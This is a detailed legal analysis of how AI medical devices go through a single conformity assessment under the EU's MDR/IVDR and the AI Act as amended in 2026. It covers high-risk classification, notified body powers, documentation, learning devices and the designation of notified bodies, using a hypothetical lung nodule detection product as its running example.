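# One conformity assessment for AI medical devices under the EU's medical device rules and AI Act

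## When an AI medical device falls under both laws

An AI medical device is a medical device, or a diagnostic test for samples such as blood, that is or contains an AI system. It can fall under both the EU's medical device rules and the AI Act. The medical device rules are Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices (the MDR) and Regulation (EU) 2017/746 on in vitro diagnostic medical devices (the IVDR). The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems in all sectors and applies its strictest product requirements only to "high-risk" systems.

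The manufacturer of a high-risk AI medical device must meet both sets of requirements but goes through only one conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the check of the AI requirements part of the procedure that the MDR or IVDR already prescribes. Whether a device is high-risk depends mostly on its risk class under medical device law, which the manufacturer has to determine anyway.

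### What the MDR and IVDR require

The MDR covers products from bandages to pacemakers, and the IVDR covers tests on samples taken from the body. Software falls under one or the other if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as flagging possible lung nodules (small growths that can be early cancers) on CT scans.

Manufacturers must run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, making and monitoring their devices. They must manage risks throughout the device's life, keep a technical file, and produce clinical evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. For the nodule software, that evidence must come from patients who resemble those the software is meant for. Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must collect data on its performance, report adverse events and correct faults.

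A device's class determines how much outside scrutiny it gets. The MDR has four classes, rising in risk from I through IIa and IIb to III, and the IVDR has four, from A to D. In the lowest class, the manufacturer can usually declare conformity alone. In higher classes, the manufacturer needs a notified body, which is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a member state has authorised to carry out conformity assessments under a given EU law. It audits the quality management system, reviews technical documentation and carries out inspections. If satisfied, it issues the certificate the manufacturer needs to sell the device.

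The main official explanation of how these rules combine with the AI Act is the *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (MDCG 2025-6). The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, both made up of member state representatives, endorsed it in June 2025. It does not represent the European Commission's official position and is not binding; only the Court of Justice of the EU can give binding interpretations. It matters in practice because the governments whose representatives endorsed it also supervise manufacturers and notified bodies. Some of its dates are outdated because it was published before the 2026 amendments to the AI Act.

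### The two-part test

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions, and an AI system must meet both to be high-risk by this route.

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is a safety component of such a product. Annex I lists both the MDR and the IVDR.
2. That product must undergo a conformity assessment by a third party, which for medical devices means a notified body.

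On the first condition, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat an AI system as the product itself if its provider places it on the market independently, it has its own intended purpose, and the sectoral law regulates it directly. Most stand-alone medical software would fit that description. A safety component is part of something larger, and the Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026, and the chapter on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding.

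The second condition turns on the device's class. The MDCG set out the results in a table, which in simplified form runs as follows.

| Device | Notified body involved? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, if sterile, measuring or a reusable surgical instrument | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| Products in MDR Annex XVI, which have no medical purpose (except non-invasive ones in class I) | Yes | Yes |
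| IVDR class A, not sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| Device that a health institution makes for its own use | No | No |

The last column applies where the AI is itself the device. Where the AI is only one part of a class IIb device, the answer depends on whether that part is a safety component.

### Four products

A wellness app that only plays relaxing sounds has no medical purpose, so it is not a medical device and the high-risk test does not apply to it. If its maker adds a modest medical purpose that puts the app in class I, the AI software is itself a device and meets the test's first condition. It is still not high-risk, because no notified body assesses it. Some AI Act rules apply whatever the device's class, including the bans on certain AI practices in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50. Under Article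 50, an app that chats with its users must generally let them know that they are dealing with an AI. Most AI medical devices do not avoid high-risk status by being in class I, because most are in class IIa or B or higher, according to the MDCG.

**Software that flags lung nodules.** The manufacturer sells this software as a product in its own right, for a stated medical purpose. If the software is in class IIb, it also needs a notified body's certificate. It then meets both conditions and is high-risk, whether or not it is also a safety component of the scanner that took the images.

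Class B is the second-lowest of the IVDR's four classes, but it requires a notified body. If a laboratory test and the AI software that interprets its results are both in class B, the software is therefore a high-risk AI system, just as it would be in class D.

**An AI scanner feature that only saves staff time** is a component of a larger device. If the scanner itself needs assessment by a notified body, whether both laws apply depends on whether the feature is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council rewrote the AI Act's definition of that term in July 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. They judged that the old definition was too unclear and might cover more systems than the risks justified.

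Under the amended Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger the health and safety of persons or property. Having a safety function now means that the component's intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to that health and safety. The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. But under Article 6(1b), a system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its maker intended.

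A feature that arranges the day's appointments to cut idle time on the scanner is outside the high-risk rules, because a breakdown would only make patients wait and annoy staff. A feature that saves time by setting the X-ray dose automatically is different, because a fault could expose a patient to too much radiation. In its draft, which predates the amendment, the European Commission reasoned the same way about AI that times the closing of lift doors, which may be there for efficiency but can injure someone when it goes wrong. The danger has to be more than theoretical, and inconvenience or slightly worse service does not count.

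The manufacturer has a good deal of control over the first way of qualifying, because it writes the instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material that are the evidence for intended purpose. It has much less control over the second, where the evidence is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail, so calling a system a workflow tool will not be enough to keep it from qualifying.

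The 2026 amendment probably helps medical software less than other products. Article 6(1a) only stops an AI system from counting as a *safety component*. It has no effect on an AI system that is itself a medical device, even one sold mainly to save time. For example, an emergency triage system helps a busy department by sorting patients by urgency, and the MDCG uses it as an example of AI that comes under Article 6(1) once it qualifies as a medical device.

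### The device's class decides

A manufacturer first classifies the device under the MDR or IVDR, and that class largely determines whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. The label "high-risk" is unfortunate because it can be mistaken for a separate verdict on the device. According to the MDCG, high-risk status does not imply a higher class under medical device law. The nodule software therefore remains in class IIb and follows the assessment route for that class.

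Medical device law sorts devices into several risk classes, while Article 6(1) of the AI Act is a yes-or-no test for whether a system is high-risk. The threshold is low enough that a class IIa app and a class III implant both count as high-risk.

Because the test depends on whether a notified body is involved, it can also classify technically identical products differently. A hospital that builds its own nodule software and uses it only in-house, under the conditions of Article 5(5) of the MDR, needs no notified body, so its software is not high-risk. The same software would be high-risk if a company sold it. The MDCG acknowledged that in-house AI carries risks of its own and promised further guidance on it.

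### Section A, Section B and the choice of one procedure

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements (Articles 8 to 15) apply directly to products under the laws in Section A, which include the MDR and IVDR. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to products under the laws in Section B, such as those on cars and aircraft, and equivalent requirements are to be added later to each sector's own rules. The AI Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B and required the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. A proposal to take medical devices out of the Act's direct requirements as well is still before the legislature. The TÜV-Verband (2026) opposed it on behalf of German testing companies in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*.

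Under Article 43(3), the manufacturer of a device covered by the laws in Section A follows the medical device procedure, and the AI requirements become part of it. The same holds for a device that also appears in Annex III, the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. A second procedure, with its own certificate for the AI, would have examined much of the same software, risk analysis and test results again. The MDR and IVDR already deal with the risks of medical software, but they do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The European Parliament and Council named these as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. The AI Act is meant to fill that gap.

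An AI medical device that goes through a single conformity assessment must still meet two sets of requirements. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, described the AI Act's requirements as adding to the existing device obligations rather than replacing them. However, the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where an AI Act requirement can be limited because a Section A law already gives equivalent or better protection.

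### When the rules start to apply

The AI Omnibus postponed the date from which the high-risk rules apply to AI medical devices from 2 August 2027 to **2 August 2028**. Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. For high-risk systems under Annex III, the rules apply from 2 December 2027.

The two main reasons the legislature gave for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The standards matter because if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has formally recognised, its system is presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on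 quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The MDCG had read the original rule as applying to each unit, so a copy sold after the start date would have had to comply even if an identical copy sold the day before did not. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, the relevant date is now when the first unit of that type and model lawfully reached the EU market.

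Suppose the manufacturer of the nodule software first sells it in March 2028. If a private clinic buys the same version in 2031, the software still does not have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and the manufacturer needs no additional certification to sell it. If the manufacturer rebuilds the detection model in 2032 so that it also estimates whether a nodule is malignant, that is very likely a significant change in design. The new version would then have to meet those requirements in full and pass the single assessment before going on sale.

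The effect of smaller changes is less clear. Recital 39 protects a system "as long as the design" is unchanged, but it also ties the loss of protection to a *significant* change and does not specify whether routine retraining on new scans would count as one. The Act does define "substantial modification", as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, but it uses that term to determine when a system that has already passed an AI Act assessment needs a new one. Until there is guidance, manufacturers have some reason to launch before August 2028 and then leave the design alone, even though updates often improve this kind of software.

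The grace period ends on 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by then even if the design has not changed. The Act does not define "public authority", so it is unclear whether a state-run hospital counts as one. If it does, a company selling nodule software mainly to public hospitals would have a two-year grace period instead of an open-ended one.

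## What the single assessment checks, and on what documents

A notified body that checks the AI Act's requirements within a medical device assessment has some extra powers, mainly over the data behind the AI. The manufacturer submits one technical file and can run one quality management system, as long as both cover the AI. Most of this is clear from the legislation, but it is less clear what certificate the manufacturer receives and how the assessment applies to a device that keeps learning.

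### What Article 43(3) adds to the medical device procedure

The first subparagraph of Article 43(3) of the AI Act keeps the medical device procedure and makes Articles 8 to 15 part of it. Those articles cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The notified body must also assess the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. The 2024 text did not mention this system and applied only four passages of Annex VII, the AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies, all on examining the technical documentation, data and model. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added the quality system, along with points 3 and 5 of the annex. They described the change as a technical correction to match the duties that Article 16 already places on providers, the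 AI Act's term for manufacturers.

The points of Annex VII that now apply work as follows.

- Point 3 covers the quality system. The manufacturer submits a list of its AI systems, the technical documentation for each, and a description of the quality system. The notified body decides whether that system meets Article 17 and gives its reasons. It also examines later changes to the system or the list.
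- Under point 4.3, the notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as its task requires. Training data are what the model learns from, validation data help developers tune it, and testing data provide an independent check at the end.
- Under point 4.4, it can demand more evidence or further tests. If the manufacturer's own tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
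- Point 4.5 opens up the model, including its parameters, as a last resort. The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable means and then make a reasoned request. Trade secret and intellectual property law still apply.
- The fifth paragraph of point 4.6 deals with bad training data. The manufacturer must retrain the system before it applies for a new assessment, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data.
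- Point 5 continues the supervision after approval. The notified body can enter the premises where the manufacturer designs and tests the AI, carries out periodic audits, and may test the system again.

Suppose the manufacturer of the nodule software reports that the software finds 94% of nodules. The notified body could open the test scans and check whether some patients also appear in the training set, which would inflate the result. If only a tenth of the test patients are women, it could demand another test on a more balanced group, or run one itself. It would have to try such steps before asking for the model itself. If the training scans were the problem, the manufacturer would have to retrain the model and apply again.

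In MDR classes IIa and IIb and IVDR classes B and C, the notified body reviews the technical documentation of only a sample of devices before it issues a certificate. The sample contains at least one device per generic device group in classes IIb and C, and at least one per category of devices in classes IIa and B. The MDCG concluded that the same sampling rules apply to the AI Act part of the assessment. A manufacturer with three similar class IIb products could therefore bring all of them to market after the notified body had examined the data for only one.

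The MDCG gave that answer before the Omnibus added point 3, which requires the application to include the technical documentation for every AI system the quality system covers. Submitting a file does not oblige the notified body to examine it in depth, so notified bodies can probably still assess only a sample.

### The dispute over data testing

The European Commission's 2025 proposal for the Omnibus would have removed notified bodies' powers over data. It included the assessment of the quality system but dropped points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 and the fifth paragraph of point 4.6 for all products under Section A laws. BSI (2026), a certification company and notified body for medical devices, warned in a position paper that notified bodies would no longer be allowed to review or test datasets, so bias, gaps or inappropriate use of data might go undetected. It asked the legislature to restore the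 four references.

BSI probably overstated the legal effect. Article 10, on data, would still have been part of the assessment, so a notified body could have asked how the manufacturer chose and checked its scans. But the notified body would have lost the AI Act's express right to look at the scans and run its own tests, and would have depended much more on the manufacturer's description. That would still have been a serious loss, because an accurate description can miss a fault. For example, a manufacturer could truthfully record that two radiologists labelled every scan, even though both had overlooked the same small nodules.

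BSI sells these assessments, so it has a commercial interest in their scope. But its argument does not depend on that interest, and under the final law, all four passages apply, as BSI argued.

### One file and one quality system

Under Article 11(2) of the AI Act, the manufacturer must draw up a single set of technical documentation containing everything that both laws require. Other kinds of integration are optional. Article 8(2) lets the manufacturer build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into its existing medical device procedures, and the MDCG strongly encourages this. Article 9(10) allows the same for risk management, and Article 17(3) for the quality system.

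*New Guidance On The Interplay Between Medical Device Regulations* (2025), by the Danish law firm Plesner, says manufacturers must still address data governance, transparency, bias mitigation and logging in full, wherever they put them in the file.

The table compares what the MDR file for the nodule software already contains with what the AI Act's file must cover. Annex II of the MDR covers documentation of the device itself, and Annex III covers surveillance after it goes on sale. Annex IV of the AI Act lists the minimum contents of the AI documentation. The last column is a judgement based mainly on the MDCG's answers.

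| Subject in the AI Act file | Closest material in the MDR file | Already covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, versions, software architecture | Description of the device and its software | Mostly |
| Risk management | Analysis of risks to health and safety | Mostly; add risks to fundamental rights |
| Monitoring after sale | Post-market surveillance plan | Mostly; add interaction with other AI systems |
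| Accuracy and robustness | Clinical evaluation, software validation | Partly; add accuracy for specific patient groups |
| Cybersecurity | Protection against unauthorised access | Partly; add attacks on the training data and model |
| Data governance | Clinical data from representative patients | New for the training data |
| Logging | No direct equivalent | New |
| Human oversight | Safe design and usability | New as a separate requirement |

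The manufacturer can reuse much of its clinical evidence to show accuracy. According to Plesner, the AI Act adds no new requirements for clinical investigations but requires validation of the AI's performance. Under Article 9(8), the manufacturer must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. It must also explain in the file why those metrics suit the system. A clinical study that reports only an overall detection rate may not be enough if the software performs differently in, say, older patients or heavy smokers.

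The cybersecurity requirements overlap in a similar way. The MDR requires protection against intruders, and the AI Act also requires protection against threats such as data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Products that comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, are treated as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but that law does not cover medical devices.

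Data governance is likely to take the most work. The clinical evidence under the MDR shows how the finished software performs on patients. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, the manufacturer must also document the data used to develop it, including where the scans came from, why they were originally collected, who labelled them, how the manufacturer cleaned them, what biases it looked for and which gaps it found. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, suited to the setting in which clinics will use the software and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If all the training scans came from two university hospitals with the same brand of scanner, the manufacturer would have to consider whether the model will work in a small clinic with older equipment. Some of this information is hard to reconstruct years later, particularly for data bought from a supplier.

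Logging means that the software automatically records events during use, so that the manufacturer can trace faults and spot declining performance. Annex IV has no separate entry for logging, but it still belongs in the documentation, which must demonstrate compliance with all the requirements. As long as most harmonised standards are missing, the manufacturer must also describe in detail its own solution for each requirement.

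Human oversight has some basis in existing practice, and the MDCG accepts that manufacturers can treat it as risk control. For nodule software, oversight might mean showing the radiologist the marked region and making it easy to reject. But more human control is not always safer. The MDCG's example is a highly autonomous surgical device, whose software should not let a person intervene at a critical moment if that would leave the patient at risk.

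Small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must produce and notified bodies must accept. The form covers only the AI Act's part of the file, so the MDR documentation stays as long as before.

Finally, the manufacturer signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes sole responsibility for compliance. Under Annex V of the AI Act, a single declaration can cover the AI Act and any other EU law that requires one, such as the MDR. If the system processes personal data, as nodule software does, the manufacturer must also declare compliance with EU data protection law.

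### One certificate or two

The AI Act leaves open whether the manufacturer receives one certificate or two. In the Act's own procedure, set out in full in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, a notified body that approves a system issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The second paragraph of point 4.6 of Annex VII provides for this certificate, but Article 43(3) applies only the fifth paragraph of that point to medical devices. This suggests that there is no separate AI certificate and that the MDR or IVDR certificate covers both sets of requirements.

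Other provisions are hard to reconcile with this. The fifth paragraph of point 4.6 is about a decision to refuse the AI certificate, and point 5.3 allows extra tests on systems that already have one. Article 44 limits Annex VII certificates to five years for AI systems covered by Annex I. That limit would apply to nothing if no such system could receive an AI certificate.

One certificate is still the better reading, because the legislature listed the applicable points individually and left out the paragraph that creates a second certificate. The inconsistencies look like poor drafting, but they matter if a device meets only one of the two sets of requirements. Suppose the nodule software meets the MDR, but its training data fall short of Article 10. Because the AI requirements are part of the medical device assessment, the notified body would presumably have to refuse the MDR certificate.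 This is not explicit in the Act or the MDCG's guidance, and the MDCG does not explain what an MDR certificate should state about the AI Act. Plesner noted in 2025 that the guidance did not specify how notified bodies should coordinate the two frameworks.

### Devices that keep learning

The two laws treat changes to an approved device differently. This is a particular problem for AI that continues to learn in use.

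Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning are not a substantial modification, and so need no new assessment, if the manufacturer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the initial assessment. The MDR has no such exemption. Section 4.10 of its Annex IX requires the manufacturer to inform the notified body of any change to an approved device that could affect its safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

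Suppose the nodule software learns from radiologists' corrections. The manufacturer's plan allows a monthly update if, on a fixed set of test scans, the new version finds at least as many nodules and raises no more false alarms. Under the AI Act, these updates need no new assessment. On a plain reading of the MDR, however, each update could affect performance, so the manufacturer would have to report it and wait for a decision, and the AI Act's exemption would save very little.

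The MDCG tried to close this gap by interpretation. In its view, a planned change that the notified body has already assessed is not a change to the certified device under section 4.10, or under the matching section 4.11 in the IVDR. A reasonable argument for this view is that the notified body approved the device together with a plan for its development, so an update within the plan does not change what was approved. The plan has to be specific and include the expected performance at the start and a method for validating later changes.

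The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, welcomes this reading but doubts that all notified bodies will follow it. The guidance is not binding, and a notified body that skips a review could later be accused of omitting one that section 4.10 required. Hogan Lovells adds that notified bodies tend to be strict, partly because Court of Justice case law has increased their liability risks. The MDR also requires software to give repeatable results, which is difficult for a learning system if "repeatable" means the same output for the same scan every time.

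Many AI products do not learn in use, but their manufacturers periodically release new versions trained on more data. Planned retraining should not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act either. The exemption in Article 43(4) mentions only systems that continue to learn after they reach the market, but the Act's general definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the initial assessment did not foresee. The position under the MDR is less certain, because the MDCG's answer on section 4.10 deals only with systems that keep learning.

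Until the EU issues specific guidance, a manufacturer would be wise to agree the plan with its notified body in advance, including which updates it still has to report. Hogan Lovells recommends drawing on the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's guidance on such plans. Even with a good plan, the exemption would be unlikely to cover an update that added a malignancy estimate, because that would change the software's intended purpose.

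### Two tools against duplication

The Omnibus gave the Commission two tasks that should reduce duplicate work, both due about a year before the high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices.

The Commission must first decide where protection under medical device law justifies limiting an AI Act requirement. It has until 2 August 2027 to do this through delegated acts, which are binding rules, under Article 2(13). It must specify which AI systems benefit, which requirements it is limiting, how far and on what conditions, without lowering the overall level of protection. This is a smaller concession than machinery received, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced* notes, because the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices wherever the Commission does not limit them.

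How much relief manufacturers get depends on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence. Risk management and the quality system are the most likely candidates for relief, since the MDR already has detailed rules on both. Relief is less likely for data governance and logging because the MDR has few equivalent rules. The delegated acts can limit only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. They cannot limit Article 72 on monitoring after sale, even though it overlaps heavily with the MDR. They also cannot limit Article 43, so the single assessment will stay.

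The second task is to issue guidelines, due by 1 August 2027, on how to use Articles 8(2), 9(10) and 17(3). They should show manufacturers how to fit the AI Act's requirements into existing documentation, risk management and quality systems without repeating work. Unlike the delegated acts, the guidelines cannot remove a requirement.

No draft delegated act appears to be public as of early December 2026. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification and leave compliance with the requirements to later guidelines.

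The timetable is tight even if the Commission meets its deadlines. After it adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore not enter into force until February 2028, six months before the high-risk rules apply. Manufacturers preparing a device for launch after August 2028 will have to start work on the full set of requirements and may learn only late which parts they could have left out.

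## Which notified bodies may carry it out

A notified body working under the MDR or IVDR already has the power to check the AI Act's requirements during a device assessment, but it must also apply for designation under the AI Act. Designation is the official decision that a body is competent to assess specified types of product under a given law. The power and the designation have different conditions, and it is unclear whether the power lasts until a body is designated.

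### The power that medical device bodies already have

Under the second subparagraph of Article 43(3), a notified body under any Section A law may assess whether a high-risk AI system meets Articles 8 to 15 only if the notifying authority has already assessed the body against four paragraphs of Article 31 of the AI Act. The notifying authority is the national authority that examines, designates and monitors notified bodies. The four paragraphs are paraphrased below from Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act.

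- Paragraph 4 requires independence from the manufacturer, from its competitors and from any other operator with an economic interest in the system.
- Paragraph 5 is about impartiality. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and may not do consultancy work that conflicts with their judgement.
- Paragraph 10 requires professional integrity and competence in the field, including when a subcontractor does the work.
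- Under paragraph 11, the body must always have enough staff who know the relevant types of AI system, data and data computing, and the Act's high-risk requirements.

BSI sees little difficulty with independence, impartiality and integrity, because the medical device rules are similar and authorities have already checked notified bodies against them. It objects on staff competence, because authorities checked whether an MDR body's staff could assess medical devices but could not have checked their knowledge of the AI Act before it existed. The wording of paragraph 11 supports BSI. For example, an assessor approved in 2019 may be very good at reviewing image software, but the authority could not have tested their knowledge of Article 10 of the AI Act.

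Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, pointed out in *The designation of notified bodies under the upcoming Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that its members were already assessing AI devices and that the MDR obliges them to keep their procedures and skills up to date. This is a fair answer on the technology but a weaker one on new requirements such as logging, and Team-NB's members agreed that they needed more technical expertise.

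The AI Omnibus added that the existing notification must provide the evidence that a body meets the four paragraphs. This could mean that an MDR designation is sufficient evidence, in which case almost every body that assesses medical software can already carry out the assessment. It could also mean that the authority's file must contain evidence of AI competence, so a body with an older designation would need a new check of its staff. An authority could resolve most of the doubt during routine monitoring by asking the body to show that its reviewers can judge a training dataset, and recording the result. BSI's objection deserves some weight because BSI is one of the bodies whose power to do the assessment would be in question.

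Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) favoured a similar solution. An MDR or IVDR designation lists codes for the kinds of device a body may assess, and member states were discussing whether to extend the software codes to cover the AI Act's requirements. Team-NB also reported discussions about ruling this route out entirely, which it said would contradict Article 43(3). The legislature kept the power but required bodies to apply for full designation.

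### Full designation under the AI Act

Notified bodies under Section A laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Read literally, the requirement covers every such body, even one that certifies only surgical scissors. Recital 18 of the Omnibus refers more narrowly to bodies that "aim to assess" high-risk AI systems, which is probably what the legislature meant.

For full designation, a body must satisfy all of Article 31. According to BSI, the requirements that go beyond the medical device rules include cybersecurity and taking part in coordination between notified bodies. The body applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. Under Article 30(4), the body can start work if none of them objects within two weeks. This period is two months if the application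 relied on documents other than an accreditation certificate.

The European Union's AI Omnibus tried to make designation quicker. Article 28(8) lets a body seek designation under the AI Act and a Section A law together, through a single application and a unified assessment. Bodies that already hold the sectoral designation can use the procedure too. Under Article 28(9), the authority that handles MDR designations also handles the combined procedure, unless the member state chooses another. Article 29(4) lets a body reuse the documents and certificates from its existing designation.

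However, the single application is available only "where the relevant Union harmonisation legislation provides for" it, and BSI says the MDR does not. Article 38(2) of the MDR requires an applicant to specify the conformity assessment activities "as defined in this Regulation", which do not obviously include activities under the AI Act. BSI was commenting on the Commission's proposal, but the condition is still in the final text. Recital 17 names the MDR and IVDR as examples of the laws concerned but repeats the condition, so it does little to settle whether the MDR meets it.

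Governments saw the problem during the negotiations. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects member states' remarks on a February 2026 draft. In it, Germany proposed deletions that it considered necessary for the single application to achieve its aim, and Ireland asked the Commission to clarify what would count as a single application.

If BSI is right, a notified body designated under the MDR has to file a separate application under the AI Act, though it can reuse its documents. A body designated under both the MDR and the IVDR still has to apply only once, and its AI Act designation then covers both laws. Belgium doubted that this would work, because it seems to require a central authority that not every member state will have.

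Belgium also found a contradiction that remains in the final law. Article 29(4) requires existing bodies to send their application to the medical device authority, even if the member state has given the combined procedure to a separate AI authority under Article 28(9). The authorities have to cooperate, so one would probably forward the file to the other, but it would be safer for an applicant to ask first.

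BSI wanted the legislature to treat AI Act designation as an extension of scope. Authorities would take independence, impartiality and governance as already proven and examine only what is new, mainly competence in AI and the ability to assess datasets. The final law tells authorities to avoid unnecessary duplication and build on existing procedures, but still requires a designation covering the whole of Article 31. How much work that involves will depend on the authority. One that accepts the MDR file as proof of governance would in effect be granting an extension of scope.

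### The codes that define a body's scope

A body designated under the AI Act may assess only the types of AI system its designation covers. Annex XIV, which the Omnibus added, lists the codes for these types. AIP codes identify the product law, AIH codes identify the AI technology, and AIB codes are for biometric systems such as remote facial recognition.

The nodule software needs a body with AIP 0111, which refers to the MDR (point 11 of Section A). Because the software analyses CT scans, the body also needs AIH 0204, which covers machine learning systems that process images and video. The table applies the same method to some other products.

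| Product | Product law code | Technology code |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule software | AIP 0111 (MDR) | AIH 0204, images and video |
| Software that detects irregular heartbeats in ECG recordings | AIP 0111 (MDR) | AIH 0202, signals and audio |
| Software that interprets tables of blood test values | AIP 0112 (IVDR) | AIH 0201, structured data |
| Nodule software that also drafts the radiologist's report with generative AI | AIP 0111 (MDR) | AIH 0204 and AIH 0301, generative AI |

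A manufacturer should therefore check its notified body's codes before adding a feature. A body with AIP 0111 and AIH 0204 could assess the basic nodule software, but probably not the version that writes reports. Software that keeps learning from radiologists' corrections is harder to classify, because AIH 0205 covers systems that "learn from their environment" and Annex XIV does not explain whether users' corrections count.

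The codes are in addition to those a body already holds under the MDR. France wanted Annex XIV to allow cross-references to existing codes, so that bodies already notified for medical software could be designated more easily. Germany wanted the annex deleted, because most EU product laws leave such codes to be set elsewhere. The legislature kept a separate list, which the Commission can amend by delegated act.

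### When the existing power ends

The provisions on timing are inconsistent. Article 43(3) lets medical device bodies assess AI and sets a deadline for them to apply for designation, but it sets no end date for their power to assess. Under Recital 18, they should have that power "for 18 months from 27 July 2026", or until late January 2028. The high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices only on 2 August 2028, about six months after that period ends. Recital 43 and the introduction to Annex XIV also reserve AI Act assessments for designated bodies, with no exception for Article 43(3).

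Read literally, Recital 18 would end the power six months before August 2028, when manufacturers first have to undergo the assessment. That would be a strange way to prepare for that date, though the power would still have some use. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements but not Article 43 itself, so a manufacturer could ask for an early check.

The drafting history suggests how this happened. The February 2026 draft of the recital only required bodies to apply within 18 months. Germany objected that Article 43(3) described no interim phase, asked what would happen to new bodies that wanted to apply later, and called for deleting the deadline. The final recital answers Germany's question by allowing bodies to apply "during and after" the 18 months. But it also turns the 18 months from the period for applying into the period for which the power lasts, a change the legislature did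 not make in the article. Osborne Clarke had already described the proposed rule as transitional, while BSI complained that it did not specify what bodies could do in the meantime.

The result has at least four possible readings. The choice between them matters most for a notified body that applied on time and is still waiting for a decision when the high-risk rules start.

| Reading | Main support | Can a body with a pending application assess AI in August 2028? |
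|---|---|---|
| Only designated bodies can ever assess AI | Recital 43 and Annex XIV | No |
| The power lasts 18 months | Recital 18 | No |
| The power lasts until the authority decides on an application made in time | Article 43(3), read in light of its deadline | Yes |
| The power has no end | The bare wording of Article 43(3) | Yes, and so can a body that never applied |

The third reading is the most convincing. Recitals help to interpret a law, but under settled case law of the Court of Justice they cannot override its articles, which counts against a fixed end in January 2028. Annex XIV is a stronger obstacle because annexes are binding. But its introduction is a general statement in a list of codes, and if it prevailed, the specific power in Article 43(3) would never have any effect. An unlimited power would leave little point in requiring bodies to apply. Still, the article does not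 expressly tie the power to a pending application, so a court could disagree.

Suppose the manufacturer of the nodule software has a new version ready in September 2028, and its notified body is still waiting for a decision on its December 2027 application. On the third reading, the body can carry out the whole assessment and issue the certificate. If the power has lapsed, the body can still examine the software under the MDR but cannot complete the single assessment, because the AI requirements are part of it. The manufacturer would have to wait or move to a designated body, if one with the right codes had capacity. Team-NB warned in 2022 that manufacturers with AI devices already on the market might have no body able to process their changes during designation.

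No official interpretation of the 18 months appears to be public as of early December 2026. The MDCG's guidance predates the Omnibus. The Commission's planned guidelines on the competences and designation procedure of AI Act bodies would be the natural place to address the question, although they would not be binding. Until then, the safest course for a notified body is to apply as early as its authority will accept an application, because once designated it no longer depends on the Article 43(3) power.

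### National authorities and designations in late 2026

A body can apply only if there is a notifying authority to receive its application. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. Many seem to have missed the deadline.

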